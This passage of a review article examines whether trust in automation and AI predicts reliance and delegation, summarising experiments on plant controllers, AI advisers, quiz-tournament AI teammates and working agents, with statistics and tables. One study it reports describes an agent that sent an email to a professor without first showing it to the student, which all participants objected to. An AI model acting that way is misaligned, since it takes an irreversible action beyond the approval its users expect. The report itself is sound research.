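Subtracting self-confidence from trust does not always predict reliance on automation. Williams and colleagues cite an experiment in which people detecting signals with an automated aid kept relying on it even though they trusted it less than themselves. They also cite evidence that people with high trust and high self-confidence tend to prefer more automation. Subtraction would miss this because it treats someone who rates both at 9 the same as someone who rates both at 2. Williams and colleagues also modeled data from 340 people playing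 a game with automated help, and likewise found that the difference between the two ratings did not account for every combination of trust and self-confidence.

Ratings of trust and self-confidence have no natural unit, so people may not switch exactly where the two are equal. It is safer to treat the rule as a tendency to delegate more as trust rises relative to self-confidence.

### Patton's three experiments

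Patton tested the comparison on much larger samples. In all three experiments, people first did a task both with and without an automated aid, then chose whether to have the aid. As in delegation, they chose before seeing the aid's output. But the aid only gave alerts or advice, so people delegated part of the watching or searching and still carried out every action themselves.

About 150 students took part in the warehouse experiment. They had to dispatch each truck within three seconds of it filling up, while matching the codes on packages. The aid displayed the word "DISPATCH" when it classified a truck as full, and was right on 13 of every 15 trucks. Each student decided twice whether to use it, once when the package codes were easy to tell apart and once when they were hard.

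Students who never chose the aid trusted it less than those who chose it once or twice, but those who chose it twice trusted it no more than those who chose it once. Self-confidence was highest among students who never chose the aid, lower among those who chose it once and lowest among those who chose it twice. The difference between trust and self-confidence separated the three groups most clearly.

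The results fit the tendency Lee and Moray found, but not a strict rule that people use an aid only when their trust in it exceeds their self-confidence. On average, students rated their self-confidence about one point above their trust, yet they chose the aid in 55% of easy blocks and 60% of hard ones.

Patton asked about trust and self-confidence after each block of choices, to avoid drawing attention to trust before students decided. Some students may therefore have trusted the aid more because they had just used it.

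The harder codes had no detectable effect on whether students chose the aid. Students matched fewer packages correctly (81% rather than 93%) and rated their workload as higher, but their self-confidence in dispatching trucks hardly changed. Students who had first practiced without the aid chose it 65% of the time, compared with 51% of those who had started with it. Trust minus self-confidence was almost the same in both groups, so something else caused this difference. Patton suggests that starting without help made the aid's benefit more obvious.

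The two ship-detection experiments varied the difficulty of the task the aid helped with. Participants moved their own ship around a screen and watched how other ships responded. One ship was hostile and either hunted the participant's ship by moving closer or shadowed it by copying its movements. The aid highlighted ships it classified as likely to be hostile.

In the first of these experiments, the aid raised the accuracy of 50 participants from 26% to 43%. They chose it more often with 20 ships on the screen (63%) than with five (52%), although a test across all four numbers of ships found no reliable difference. Use of the aid correlated at 0.25 with trust and at 0.27 with trust minus self-confidence. Both correlations narrowly missed statistical significance, so they are only weak evidence that comparing trust with self-confidence predicts use, and they give no reason to prefer that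 comparison to trust alone.

Participants who were less accurate without the aid were no more likely to use it (the correlation was 0.007). They may not have known how badly they were doing. In the next experiment, the correlation between self-confidence and accuracy was only 0.34.

That experiment used 2, 15 or 28 ships and had 86 participants after exclusions. The table below gives the averages, with trust and self-confidence rated from 1 to 5.

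| | 2 ships | 15 ships | 28 ships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 74% | 56% | 49% |
| Trust in the aid | 3.20 | 3.28 | 3.49 |
| Self-confidence | 3.31 | 2.37 | 2.17 |
| Chose the aid | 45% | 78% | 83% |

As the number of ships increased from two to 15, use of the aid rose by 33 percentage points and self-confidence fell by almost a full point, but trust hardly changed. Trust alone would not have predicted the large rise in delegation.

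Overall, use of the aid correlated 0.12 with trust, −0.28 with self-confidence and 0.32 with trust minus self-confidence. The difference accounted for about 10% of the variance in use, compared with 1–2% for trust alone, but it predicted use only slightly better than self-confidence alone did. Patton pooled several blocks from each person, so these figures mix differences between people with changes within each person. When there were only two ships, trust minus self-confidence had almost no relation to use.

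Patton also asked participants directly whether the automation was better at the task than they were. This seems to match the rule more closely than subtracting one rating from another, but the combined answers were slightly worse at predicting use, with a correlation of 0.24.

It is less clear whether perceived workload had its own effect. Patton concludes that it did, because participants rated 15 ships as much harder than two and used the aid much more with 15. But across individuals, the correlation between rated difficulty and use was about −0.01. In a statistical model that included all the measures, a larger number of ships and lower self-confidence predicted use, but trust, perceived workload and perceived difficulty did not. When Patton left the number of ships out of the model, trust did predict use, though less strongly than self-confidence.

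Patton had planned a more direct test. Some participants first saw only two ships, to make 15 seem harder, and others first saw 28, to make 15 seem easier. The manipulation failed because both groups rated 15 ships as about equally hard, so the experiment couldn't test whether making a task feel harder leads people to delegate more of it.

### The correlation in published experiments

Patton's experiments followed a review of earlier work. The 2023 dissertation contains the first version of this review, and Patton and Wickens published a later one in 2024. The numbers for correlations and samples below come from the dissertation.

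Patton searched Google Scholar, the journal *Human Factors* and the proceedings of the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society for articles on trust combined with dependence, compliance or reliance. Articles had to measure trust with a questionnaire and behaviour as either use of the automation or agreement with it. Patton excluded articles that reported only people's accuracy, since a person can be accurate without relying on the automation. The search produced 14 articles on trust and reliance in general, four that varied workload and six that varied the automation's reliability.

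The average correlation of 0.15 mentioned earlier comes from the dissertation's results, with a standard deviation of 0.27, though other passages give the average as 0.13 or 0.11. These discrepancies don't affect the conclusion, because the 25 correlations with use or agreement in Patton's table average about 0.15, or about 0.16 when weighted by number of participants. The published version also calls the average correlation "quite low".

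Chance explains some of the spread. If the true correlation were 0.15 in every experiment, experiments with 25 people would usually find correlations between −0.26 and 0.51. The average may also be slightly too high. Patton notes that one article reported the value of a significant correlation but not of a non-significant one, and that many other articles reported too little to be included.

Only six of the 25 correlations concern people deciding whether to use automation at all, the closest match to delegation. Five come from the pasteurisation plants. The sixth, 0.47, comes from 23 people who tried a car's automatic parking system. The simple average of the six is 0.07, but there were so few participants that the true figure could be well above or below that. The review therefore provides much less evidence about delegation than about agreement.

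In a separate analysis of monitoring, Patton found that people who trusted automation more spent less time looking at it, with an average correlation of −0.31. Patton suggests that monitoring may be the best behavioural measure of trust. This seems premature, because the average comes from three correlations, two from the same 35 drivers and one from six plant operators.

The experiments that varied workload gave mixed results. In one, people with a heavier workload trusted the automation more and accepted its recommendations more often. In another, people's trust did not change, but they looked at the automated task less. In a third, they looked at it less even though their trust had fallen, perhaps because they were too busy to check.

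The results for reliability were more consistent. In the dissertation, Patton found that trust and reliance tended to rise when automation became more reliable, but the articles reported too few numbers to compare the increases. The earlier finding that trust ratings rose twice as fast as reliance comes from the published version. If an improvement to a system raised trust by 10 points on a 100-point scale, we might expect people to rely on it in only about 5 more cases out of 100.

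The exact ratio depends on how researchers put ratings and behaviour on a common scale, so we shouldn't apply it mechanically. Still, a company that improves its software and then surveys its users will probably overestimate how much the users' behaviour has changed.

### When trust matters more

Even with an average near 0.15, trust could strongly affect behaviour in some situations and have no effect in others. The experiment in *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm* is relevant to the two requirements described earlier, a noticeable choice and some risk.

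While participants did the flight task, a second system signalled possible problems. It was right 90% of the time in one condition and 60% in the other. Its errors were mostly false alarms for some participants and mostly missed problems for others. Each participant was also in either a high-risk or a low-risk group.

False alarms made people less likely to respond to later alarms, and the analysis suggested that this was partly because they lowered trust. Missed problems made people less willing to leave things alone when the system was silent, but lower trust did not seem to explain this. The difference fits the proposed requirement of a noticeable choice, because people have to decide whether to act on an alarm but can easily overlook silence. When the researchers separated trust in how the system worked from trust in what it was for, these components linked the system's errors to behaviour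 only in the high-risk group.

This is the best direct evidence for both requirements, but the researchers assigned the errors and the level of risk, not trust itself. So something else that changed along with trust, such as annoyance at the false alarms, could have produced part of the result.

*The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) studied 17 US Army aviators in a more recent flight simulation. The aviators managed four tasks at once for about five minutes at a time. They could hand any task to automation whenever they liked, at little risk, and the system also prompted them to do so when their performance dropped. They filled in a trust questionnaire after each of the four trials.

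Neither the aviators' general tendency to trust automation nor their trust in this system predicted how often they delegated without a prompt, whether they followed prompts, or how long they left the automation on. They also used it about equally at 70% and 90% reliability. The type of task made a large difference, as the table shows.

| Task | Trials in which aviators delegated without a prompt |
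|---|---|
| Managing resources | 59 of 68 (87%) |
| Tracking a target | 51 of 68 (75%) |
| Communications | 25 of 68 (37%) |
| Monitoring the system | 24 of 68 (35%) |

A single trust score could hardly have predicted this pattern, because the automation did four different jobs. Aviators may also have handed over the tasks that needed constant attention, whatever they thought of the automation. Higher workload made them more likely to accept a prompt. With 17 people, the experiment could easily have missed a modest association between trust and delegation.

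Driving simulators make it easier to add a sense of danger. Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025), in *How Can I Trust You?*, had 40 people drive with a system that handled the steering and speed. The drivers could watch videos on a tablet, but were responsible for safety and could take back control at any time. The low-risk drive was in sunny weather. In the high-risk drive, heavy rain reduced visibility, the car swerved slightly towards the lane marking four times, and the researchers told drivers that half their payment depended on their performance. About eight times in each drive, the drivers said aloud how much they trusted the system.

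| | Low-risk drive | High-risk drive |
|---|---|---|
| Average trust, from 1 to 7 | 5.72 | 3.77 |
| Average number of manual takeovers | 1.32 | 3.32 |
| Share of time looking at the video | 42% | 27% |

Trust, use of the automation and monitoring all changed in the direction we would expect if lower trust made people less willing to rely on the system. Drivers had a real choice and felt some risk, so the result is compatible with the two proposed requirements. Ratings again changed more than behaviour. Trust fell by about 1.8 standard deviations, while takeovers rose by 1.1 and time spent on the video fell by 0.7.

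But the comparison can't show that trust caused the change. Rain might make someone take the wheel whether or not they had lost trust in the automation. The swerves also made the automation perform worse in the high-risk drive, so its competence changed along with the danger. And because everyone did the low-risk drive first, they had more experience by the high-risk drive. Ebinger and colleagues argue that experience usually increases trust, which would have worked against their result. That is reasonable, but it doesn't rule out boredom or other effects of a second 15-minute drive.

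In a third drive, the automation failed and the car swerved into the neighbouring lane for about 20 seconds on two occasions. This happened early in the drive for half the participants and late for the others. Trust dropped by an average of 31% after early failures and 35% after late ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

The researchers could also track recovery in the early-failure group, where trust began to rise within ten seconds of the end of the second failure and kept rising over later ratings until it had fully recovered. Drivers watched the road more after the failure, but they returned to the video about as quickly as they had looked up. Their behaviour may have recovered before their trust did, although Ebinger and colleagues caution that the data can't settle this. The researchers averaged gaze over whole minutes, which would hide a short delay.

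These results show that trust and reliance can respond to the same events, at somewhat different speeds. They do not show whether risk strengthens the link between trust and behaviour, because Ebinger and colleagues compared average trust and average behaviour between drives and did not report whether the drivers who trusted the system least took over most often. A direct test would measure the correlation between drivers' trust and how often they take over, separately at low and high risk. It would need many more drivers, because reliably telling a correlation of 0.1 from one of 0.4 takes about 150 people at each level of risk.

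## Experiments with AI advisers and AI delegates

An automatic controller runs a pump, and the operator sees the effect afterwards. Most AI systems instead produce an answer, which a person can read before deciding what to do with it. Researchers have therefore studied the adoption of AI advice more often than delegation to AI.

### Trust and the adoption of advice

*Adjust for Trust* has the highest reported correlations between trust and adoption. In its first experiment, 60 people with university degrees answered science questions and 20 doctors diagnosed patients from lists of symptoms. Each participant worked through 30 problems with a simulated AI. For each problem, they answered alone, saw the AI's answer and stated confidence, and answered again. After learning the correct answer, they rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

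The researchers used lagged trust ratings and looked only at problems where the person had first disagreed with the AI. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of the AI's correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% when it was higher.

The correlations of 0.80 to 0.95 mentioned earlier describe groups of decisions that share a trust rating, not single decisions. To see how much this matters, suppose people disagree with an AI 100 times at each of five levels of trust.

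| Trust rating | Times people switch to the AI's answer, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 2 | 30 |
| 4 | 40 |
| 6 | 50 |
| 8 | 60 |
| 10 | 70 |

The five switch rates lie on a straight line, so the correlation across groups is exactly 1. Across the 500 individual decisions it is only 0.28, because many people switch and many don't at every level of trust. The trust rating would explain about 8% of the variance in those decisions. The published correlations are therefore compatible with trust ratings being modest predictors of what one person will do next.

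They also mix the between-person and within-person associations. The researchers collected the ratings needed to separate these, but their analysis pooled everyone's decisions.

Later experiments in the same paper show that people who report similar trust can behave differently. Some participants saw a short explanation supporting the AI's answer whenever their trust fell below 5. At those moments, they rejected correct advice 13% to 31% less often than participants who saw no explanation. When trust was above 8, having to wait ten seconds before giving a final answer made people less likely to accept wrong advice.

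In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) asked each participant about trust only once. The participants, 223 dermatologists, rated 24 images of skin lesions on a scale from "definitely benign" to "definitely malignant", then saw an AI's rating and could change their own. They knew that the AI was about 80% accurate, but not which of its ratings were wrong.

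Trust in the AI, measured with five statements, explained 5.8% of the variance in the weight the dermatologists gave to its advice, a correlation of about 0.24. The link was no stronger among dermatologists who were unsure of their first judgement, although Küper and colleagues inferred confidence from how close that judgement was to either end of the scale rather than asking about it.

Most of the dermatologists hardly used the AI. When they were wrong and the AI was right, they changed to the correct answer in only 10% of cases. This low reliance might have made a stronger link between trust and reliance hard to detect. But experience may explain part of the link that did appear, because more experienced dermatologists both trusted the AI less and gave its advice less weight.

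Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *Not All Trust is the Same*. They asked 298 people to imagine working in a university support office and to predict whether each of 15 students would graduate or drop out. An AI advised them with its own predictions, 11 of which were correct. About half the participants answered alone before seeing the AI's prediction, while the others saw it immediately. Participants filled in a questionnaire about trust after the last decision. They got no feedback until the end of the study, when they learned only how many of their own choices had been correct.

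Reported trust had a correlation of 0.25 with both the agreement rate and the switch rate. Spillner and colleagues conclude that trust and reliance are distinct and that researchers should measure them separately. Küper and colleagues conclude that trust predicts reliance. But a correlation of 0.25 corresponds to about 6% of the variance, so the two experiments found almost the same thing. The two teams differ in whether they emphasise that the link exists or that it is weak.

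Poor measurement can produce a low correlation, so a low correlation alone is not strong evidence that two things are distinct. Participants who answered alone first had only about six disagreements each with the AI, too few to precisely measure anyone's readiness to switch. They also had little to lose because the task was imagined.

The better evidence from Spillner and colleagues is that some factors affected trust and reliance differently. People who knew little about university studies reported lower trust in the AI but followed it just as much as others did. Answering alone first made people accept more wrong advice but had no overall effect on their trust. These results fit Lee and See's view that trust is one of several influences on behaviour.

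### Early experiments on delegation

People delegate without seeing an answer, so we might expect trust to matter more in delegation than in adoption. Two older experiments tested people's willingness to delegate, and in both the result depended on whose trustworthiness people were asked about.

In *Blame the Machine?*, Maasland and Weißmüller (2022) asked 288 students and young professionals, mostly German, to imagine running a company's information technology department. They had to predict how well ten employees would perform, to choose either whom to promote or whom to dismiss. Before starting, each participant decided once whether to make the predictions personally or let an algorithm make them. Only 66 (23%) chose the algorithm.

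Participants also answered seven questions about their general trust in technology. Each extra point of general trust multiplied the odds of choosing the algorithm by 0.97, which is practically no effect. But each extra point of confidence in this algorithm's forecasts, on a five-point scale, multiplied the odds by 2.48, and each extra point of confidence in human forecasts multiplied them by 0.45.

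The confidence figures probably overstate how well confidence predicts delegation, because Maasland and Weißmüller asked about confidence after people had chosen. Someone who has just rejected an algorithm has a reason to describe it as inaccurate. The 95% confidence interval for general trust runs from 0.50 to 1.87, so a moderate effect in either direction is possible. The statistical model also included confidence in the algorithm, which would hide the effect of general trust if general trust affects delegation mainly by raising that confidence. However, the simple correlation between general trust and the choice was only 0.06, so any effect hidden this way was small.

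Experience with the algorithm mattered more than general trust. Some participants first watched it make ten practice predictions, some of them poor. Only 15% of these participants delegated, compared with 30% of those who hadn't watched it, even though the algorithm was about as accurate as the participants.

Wahn and Schmitz (2024), in *A bonus task boosts people's willingness to offload cognition to an algorithm*, studied a more tedious task. Their 78 students had to follow up to six target circles moving among 13 identical ones. Working alone, they usually followed about three. They could then leave any of the targets to a computer partner, which never made a mistake. Students who handed over all six could work on a puzzle in the meantime.

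Students who knew the computer was flawless handed over the whole task in 82% of trials, compared with 51% among those who didn't know. Both groups could earn extra money from the puzzles but would lose money if the tracking was inaccurate, so delegation carried some risk.

This experiment did not test whether general trust in automated systems predicts delegation. Wahn and Schmitz asked students three questions about that trust, but left the score out of their analysis because the answers were too inconsistent with one another. They did analyse seven questions about how reliable and competent this particular computer partner seemed. Students who rated it more highly delegated more to it (standardised coefficient 0.25). As in the personnel experiment, students gave these ratings after making their choices.

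Wahn and Schmitz compared their results with their own earlier experiments, in which students who handed over everything had nothing left to do. Whether students had a puzzle to work on explained 28% of the variance in delegation, while knowing that the computer was flawless explained 8%. Many students said they delegated to avoid boredom. A person who trusts an AI completely may keep working because sitting idle is unpleasant.

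### Beliefs about one AI across several tasks

Biswas and colleagues avoid the timing problem by asking participants about the AI before every choice. Before seeing the AI's answer to a question, participants chose whether to answer it themselves or let the AI answer it. They were therefore delegating, although the paper's description of these choices sounds like adoption.

Each of the 240 participants answered ten questions on each of three tasks, in varying order. The simulated AI was right on 30% of grammar questions, 60% of travel-planning questions and 90% of questions about images. Before each question, participants had given an up-to-date estimate of how likely the AI was to be right and rated their self-confidence. After each question, they saw the AI's answer and the correct one, whether or not they had delegated. People who distrusted the AI therefore kept learning about it, unlike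 an operator who leaves a controller off.

Participants carried part of their beliefs about the AI from one task into the next. The AI's actual accuracy on the earlier task had no detectable effect beyond that of these beliefs.

Participants also changed their minds slowly within each task. Biswas and colleagues compared these changes with Bayes' rule, which specifies how far evidence should move a belief, given how firmly someone already holds it. To measure that firmness, the researchers asked participants what they would think of the AI if its next answer were right, and what they would think if it were wrong.

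Suppose Hana starts the grammar task expecting the AI to be 70% accurate, and holds this belief as firmly as if she had already seen it get seven of ten answers right. She then sees it get three right and seven wrong. Under Bayes' rule, she should combine the real and imagined answers, which makes 10 right out of 20, and now expect 50% accuracy. Participants changed their estimates only about half as much as the rule required, so Hana would finish at about 60%, twice the AI's true accuracy of 30%.

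Measurement error may explain part of this slowness. People answer hypothetical questions imprecisely, and random error in the benchmark makes them seem to follow it less closely than they do. Still, the estimate stayed close to one half when the researchers replaced unusable answers with several assumptions about firmness.

Both beliefs and self-confidence predicted delegation, in opposite directions. The effects are easiest to see for someone who would delegate half the time.

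| Change | Share of questions delegated |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| Believes the AI is 20 points more accurate | 59% |
| Is 20 points more self-confident | 42% |
| Both | 52% |

When both rise together, their effects nearly cancel out, as we would expect if people compared the AI with themselves, which Lee and Moray proposed for plant operators. The two effects were not very different in size, and were uncertain enough that they could be equal, although Biswas and colleagues call beliefs the dominant influence. Self-confidence reported before the first question of a task did not clearly predict the first choice, perhaps because people didn't yet know how hard the task was.

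The effect of beliefs was weakest for the image questions. Most people already delegated those, so higher expectations could add little.

The experiment leaves the link between trust and delegation uncertain. Participants rated their agreement with "I trust the system" after every question, but the main analysis of delegation used their beliefs about accuracy, which are narrower than trust. That analysis also did not separate differences between people from changes within the same person.

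### Verification despite high trust

Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati (2026), in *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI*, separated those two associations. They recruited 56 people from an Italian technical university, mostly computer science and engineering students who were used to AI. Each participant watched seven short videos of everyday activities and answered a question about the order of events in each. They inspected an answer presented as an AI's, rated their trust in the system from 0 to 4, and chose what they would do if they needed a similar video summarised:

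- reject the AI's help
- use the AI and check its output independently
- delegate fully to the AI

Across the 392 trials, trust and the strength of delegation had a correlation of 0.52. Yet in 79% of the trials with high trust (a rating of 3 or 4), people chose to check the AI's work or reject its help. The table shows the choices at each level of trust, calculated from the counts that Chiatti and colleagues report.

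| Trust rating | Trials | Reject | Use and verify | Delegate fully |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 53 | 60% | 38% | 2% |
| 2 | 122 | 46% | 52% | 2% |
| 3 | 153 | 17% | 71% | 12% |
| 4 | 64 | 0% | 58% | 42% |

As trust rose from the lowest rating to the highest, rejection of the AI went from common to nonexistent. Full delegation was rare below the highest rating, and even at that rating most people preferred to check. Trust was therefore a much better predictor of whether people would use the AI than of whether they would leave it unsupervised. People delegated fully to an AI they distrusted in only three trials.

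When people rated their trust one point above their own average, their odds of choosing stronger delegation were about 15 times higher. Someone who normally had a 9% chance of choosing full delegation would have about a 60% chance when their trust was one point higher. This is the clearest within-person association in any of the experiments with AI described here. People with higher average trust also chose stronger delegation.

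These effects are large, but they concern intentions, because participants never handed over a video and their choice had no consequences for the next trial. They rated their trust immediately before choosing, which made it easy to appear consistent by matching their choice to their rating. They had also just examined one of the system's answers, but the summary they were deciding about did not exist yet.

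The hypothetical choice probably also exaggerated people's willingness to verify. They could choose to check a video summary independently without having to watch the video. Some of those who chose verification might have skipped it in practice if they were busy.

Participants also chose stronger delegation as the session went on, with the odds rising by about 22% per task, but their trust showed no similar trend. They may have grown used to the system or become tired, and the experiment can't tell which. Either would explain a change in delegation without a change in trust.

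### The same experts delegating and adopting

Chiatti and colleagues measured neither real delegation nor real adoption. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) observed both in the same people. The study took place at quiz tournaments, where 23 experienced players formed nine teams and worked with 16 AI agents. The agents used older language models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and their accuracy on the questions ranged from about 30% to 80%.

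In one part of each game, a moderator read out a question whose clues became gradually easier, and the first player to press a buzzer could answer. An AI teammate could also buzz and answer without asking anyone. A team that answered wrongly could lose five points and the chance to answer that question again. Before any question, a team could mute an AI for the rest of the game. Leaving it unmuted amounted to delegation, because the team accepted whatever answer it might give. Gor and colleagues recorded 387 of these decisions.

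In the other part, which involved adoption, a team agreed on its own answer, saw answers from two AI teammates with explanations and confidence scores, and then chose what to submit. This produced 1,440 decisions. A muted AI still gave advice in this part, so a team could refuse to let an AI answer unsupervised and still use the AI's knowledge.

An AI's recent accuracy was the best predictor of whether a team would mute it. Teams also muted AIs up to 30% more on subjects such as music and spatial reasoning, where the AIs did worse. In one game, an AI buzzed with 90% confidence and answered "Willy Wonka" when the correct answer was Christ, and its team immediately asked to mute it.

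Teams' adoption of an AI's answer depended more on the answers themselves than on the AI's reputation or confidence score. One of the researchers watched recordings of the games to identify why teams revised their answers when they had a real choice between candidate answers. In about 55% of cases, teams followed an answer that both AIs gave, and in about a third they relied on their own knowledge of the subject. An AI's reputation and its confidence score each accounted for only about 2% of cases. Teams switched to a correct answer 82% of the time when both AIs gave it, but only 45% of the time when just one did.

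Teams also made different mistakes in delegation and adoption. In delegation, they usually trusted an AI for too long, and 73% of the times they muted one, they did so later than would have been best. This standard is harsh because it assumes that a team could foresee every answer. In adoption, teams more often rejected good advice than followed bad advice. Gor and colleagues report that teams missed 3.7% of opportunities to adopt a correct answer and were misled by the AIs in 1.5% of cases. Teams missed 60.7% of these opportunities when one of the AIs agreed with their own wrong answer.

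These results suggest that people delegate based on what they expect of a partner, but adopt its answer based largely on what they can see of that answer. A trust rating summarises expectations, so it should predict delegation better than it predicts adoption. The tournament couldn't test this because Gor and colleagues didn't record how much the teams trusted each AI. The players also decided in teams, and there were only nine, so the habits of a few teams could have influenced many of the decisions.

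### Why the results differ

The experiments that measured trust or beliefs about the AI differ in several ways at once.

| Experiment | Choice | What people rated | Link with the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Adjust for Trust* | Adoption | Trust in this AI, after every problem | Correlation of 0.80 to 0.95 across groups of decisions |
| Küper and colleagues | Adoption | Trust in this AI, once | Correlation of about 0.24 across people |
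| Spillner and colleagues | Adoption | Trust in this AI, once | Correlation of 0.25 across people |
| Maasland and Weißmüller | Delegation | Trust in technology in general, once | None detected |
| Wahn and Schmitz | Delegation | Competence of this partner, once | Standardised coefficient of 0.25 |
| Biswas and colleagues | Delegation | Accuracy of this AI, before every choice | Clear positive effect |
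| Chiatti and colleagues | Intended delegation | Trust in this AI, before every choice | Correlation of 0.52 across trials |

The best-supported finding is the difference between general and specific trust. General trust in technology did not detectably predict who chose the personnel algorithm, while people's answers to questions about a particular AI or partner predicted their behaviour in every experiment that asked them. Among the dermatologists, a general tendency to trust technology was linked to trust in the particular AI, which was in turn linked to reliance on it. In the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, people who scored one point higher on a five-point scale of general trust initially estimated the AI's accuracy to be about 8 points higher. General trust seems to set a starting expectation, which people then revise as they see the AI work.

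Biswas and colleagues found, however, that general trust also predicted delegation when they accounted for current beliefs about accuracy. General trust may matter most when people know little about a system, such as when an employer first introduces it.

Much of the remaining spread in results comes from what the researchers correlated. As the invented figures above show, similar behaviour can produce a correlation of 0.9 across groups of decisions and 0.25 across people. Asking about trust just before each choice may also produce a stronger correlation than asking once at the end.

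It is less clear whether hiding the answer strengthens the link. The correlation of 0.52 for intended delegation is about twice the correlations for adoption in the dermatology and student-support experiments. But Chiatti and colleagues also measured intentions, collected ratings moments before the choice and used a different unit of analysis, any of which could explain the gap. Wahn and Schmitz studied real delegation, and their coefficient for rated competence was no larger than the correlations for adoption. None of these experiments both measured trust and varied whether people saw the answer. Researchers could test the idea by asking people to rate an AI before each question, then randomly assigning them to accept or decline its help either before or after seeing its answer.

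The option to verify could matter just as much, and these experiments did not test its effect on the link between trust and delegation either. Chiatti and colleagues offered verification to everyone, and their participants delegated fully in 21% of high-trust trials and 2% of the others. Without that option, those who wanted to verify would have had to either reject the AI or delegate fully. The rates would have been 88% and 50% if they had all delegated, and would have stayed at 21% and 2% if they had all rejected the AI. The same attitudes could therefore produce very different amounts of delegation, depending on what people do when they want to check an AI's work and can't.

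## Surveys and studies of people working with AI agents

People who use AI agents at work may face deadlines, answer for mistakes or have to use a system their employer chose. Any of these could weaken the link between trust and delegation. To find out whether trust still predicts delegation in these conditions, we need to distinguish what people say they would delegate from what they actually delegate.

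### Trust in an agent, a person and a mixed team

Wheeler and colleagues asked each of their 289 respondents about nine tasks from areas such as travel, health and personal finance. For each task, respondents first said how much of it they would want an AI to do. They later rated how much they trusted an AI agent, a human worker and a team of both to complete it. On a scale from 1 to 5, average trust was 3.02 for the agent and about the same for the human worker (3.41) and the team (3.43).

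Each extra point of trust in the agent was associated with wanting 0.47 points more automation, both on five-point scales. The link is clear, but respondents were describing what they wanted from imagined agents. They rated their trust after saying how much automation they wanted, so some may have chosen a trust rating to match. The figure also mixes differences between respondents with differences between tasks. Respondents weren't asked how much of each task they would give to a human worker, so the survey can't show whether trust predicts delegation to people and to AI equally well.

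Respondents also rated how much they would want the AI to lead if it worked in a team with a person. The average was 2.65, somewhat below average trust in the agent. Wheeler and colleagues don't report how closely this rating correlated with trust. With trust held constant, however, each additional point of desired AI leadership predicted 0.20 points more desired automation, so the two ratings were not interchangeable. For example, someone may trust an agent to plan a good holiday but still want to choose the destination.

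The wish to keep valued activities had a smaller effect than trust. Each extra point of worry that automation would make life less fulfilling was associated with a 0.08-point drop in how much automation people wanted. Going from no worry to extreme worry would lower this by about 0.3 points, whereas going from no trust to complete trust would raise it by about 1.9. But the result for worry is an average over tasks as different as writing stories and tracking lost baggage. Worry about fulfilment could matter much more for writing stories, and the analysis did not test for differences between tasks.

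Only 9% of respondents' written answers included an explicit request to keep control of review, approval or the final decision. Some people may take this control for granted until an agent acts without their approval.

### What people would give up for control

Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen (2025), in *Beyond Algorithm Aversion*, tested how much people value the final say. Participants compared an algorithm with a human expert. Either one might decide automatically or only give advice, which the participant could adopt or reject. Choosing an automatic decision-maker meant delegating the decision.

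In two experiments, the algorithm and the expert invested money, with an expected return of either 3% or 21%. In a third, they picked a romantic date with an accuracy of either 75% or 95%. Participants rated their preference from 1 (definitely the expert) to 7 (definitely the algorithm). The table shows how much each advantage moved the average rating towards the algorithm.

| Decision | Participants | Algorithm offers the better result | Algorithm leaves the final say to the participant |
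|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined investment | 211 | +2.4 | +0.5 |
| Investment of £1 of real money | 210 | +2.0 | No detectable effect |
| Imagined date | 210 | +1.3 | +1.7 |

Control mattered more than accuracy in dating, but much less than returns in investment. These results don't establish a general ranking, because the researchers chose how large each advantage was. A return seven times as high is a strong reason to give up control, and a smaller difference in returns might have made control look more important. The real investment also put only £1 at risk, so we can infer little from it about what people would do with their savings.

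Schaap and colleagues did not measure trust, but telling people that a partner is more accurate should raise their expectation of good help, which is close to trust as defined here. If so, trust would predict choices less well in matters like dating, where people also care strongly about having the final say.

Even the experiment with real money relied partly on stated preferences, because its main analysis used the ratings participants gave after making a real choice.

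### Actions that people cannot undo

The 20 students in *Assistant or Actor?* used a working agent that could read and write files and send messages. The researchers assigned five tasks, so every student delegated all five. After each task, the students rated the agent's success, their trust in it and how much they wanted it to ask before acting.

| Task | Success | Trust | Wish to approve |
|---|---|---|---|
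| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Recommend one of three internships | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which file to submit for a grade | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

(The wish to approve was actually lowest for the file check, slightly below the internship recommendation.)

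The researchers conclude that students adjusted their trust to each task. But the evidence comes almost entirely from the email task, since average trust in the other four tasks differed by only 0.15 points. The wish to approve changed far more than trust. Compared with the file check, the email task lowered trust by 0.7 points and raised the wish to approve by 2.25.

All 20 students objected that the agent had sent the email without showing it to them first, including one who had told it to send the email. The researchers call this "delegation regret", meaning that a person accepts the quality of the work but regrets that the agent acted without permission. Distrust of the agent's writing therefore doesn't fully explain why the students wanted to approve the email.

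The file check had higher stakes than the email, because submitting the wrong file could lose a student marks, yet few students wanted the agent to ask first. The researchers suggest that people withdraw trust when an action is irreversible and visible to others, rather than whenever the stakes are high. They acknowledge that their tasks can't separate the effects of irreversibility and visibility. A simpler explanation may account for part of the result. The agent only identified the file and left the student to submit it, so it did nothing irreversible. It also did worst on the email, which could have lowered trust by itself.

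A task's reversibility and stakes can weaken the link between trust and delegation even when everyone's trust stays the same. Suppose five people rate their trust in an agent at 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 out of 10, and each task requires a minimum level of trust before anyone will let the agent act alone.

| Task | Minimum trust | People who delegate |
|---|---|---|
| Searching files | 2 | All five |
| Reorganising a shared folder | 5 | The three with the most trust |
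| Transferring savings | 9 | Nobody |

Trust determines who delegates the folder, but it can't predict who delegates the other two tasks because everyone makes the same choice on each. A study of only very safe or very dangerous tasks could therefore find no link between trust and delegation, even among people who would never delegate without enough trust.

### Professionals who had to use an agent

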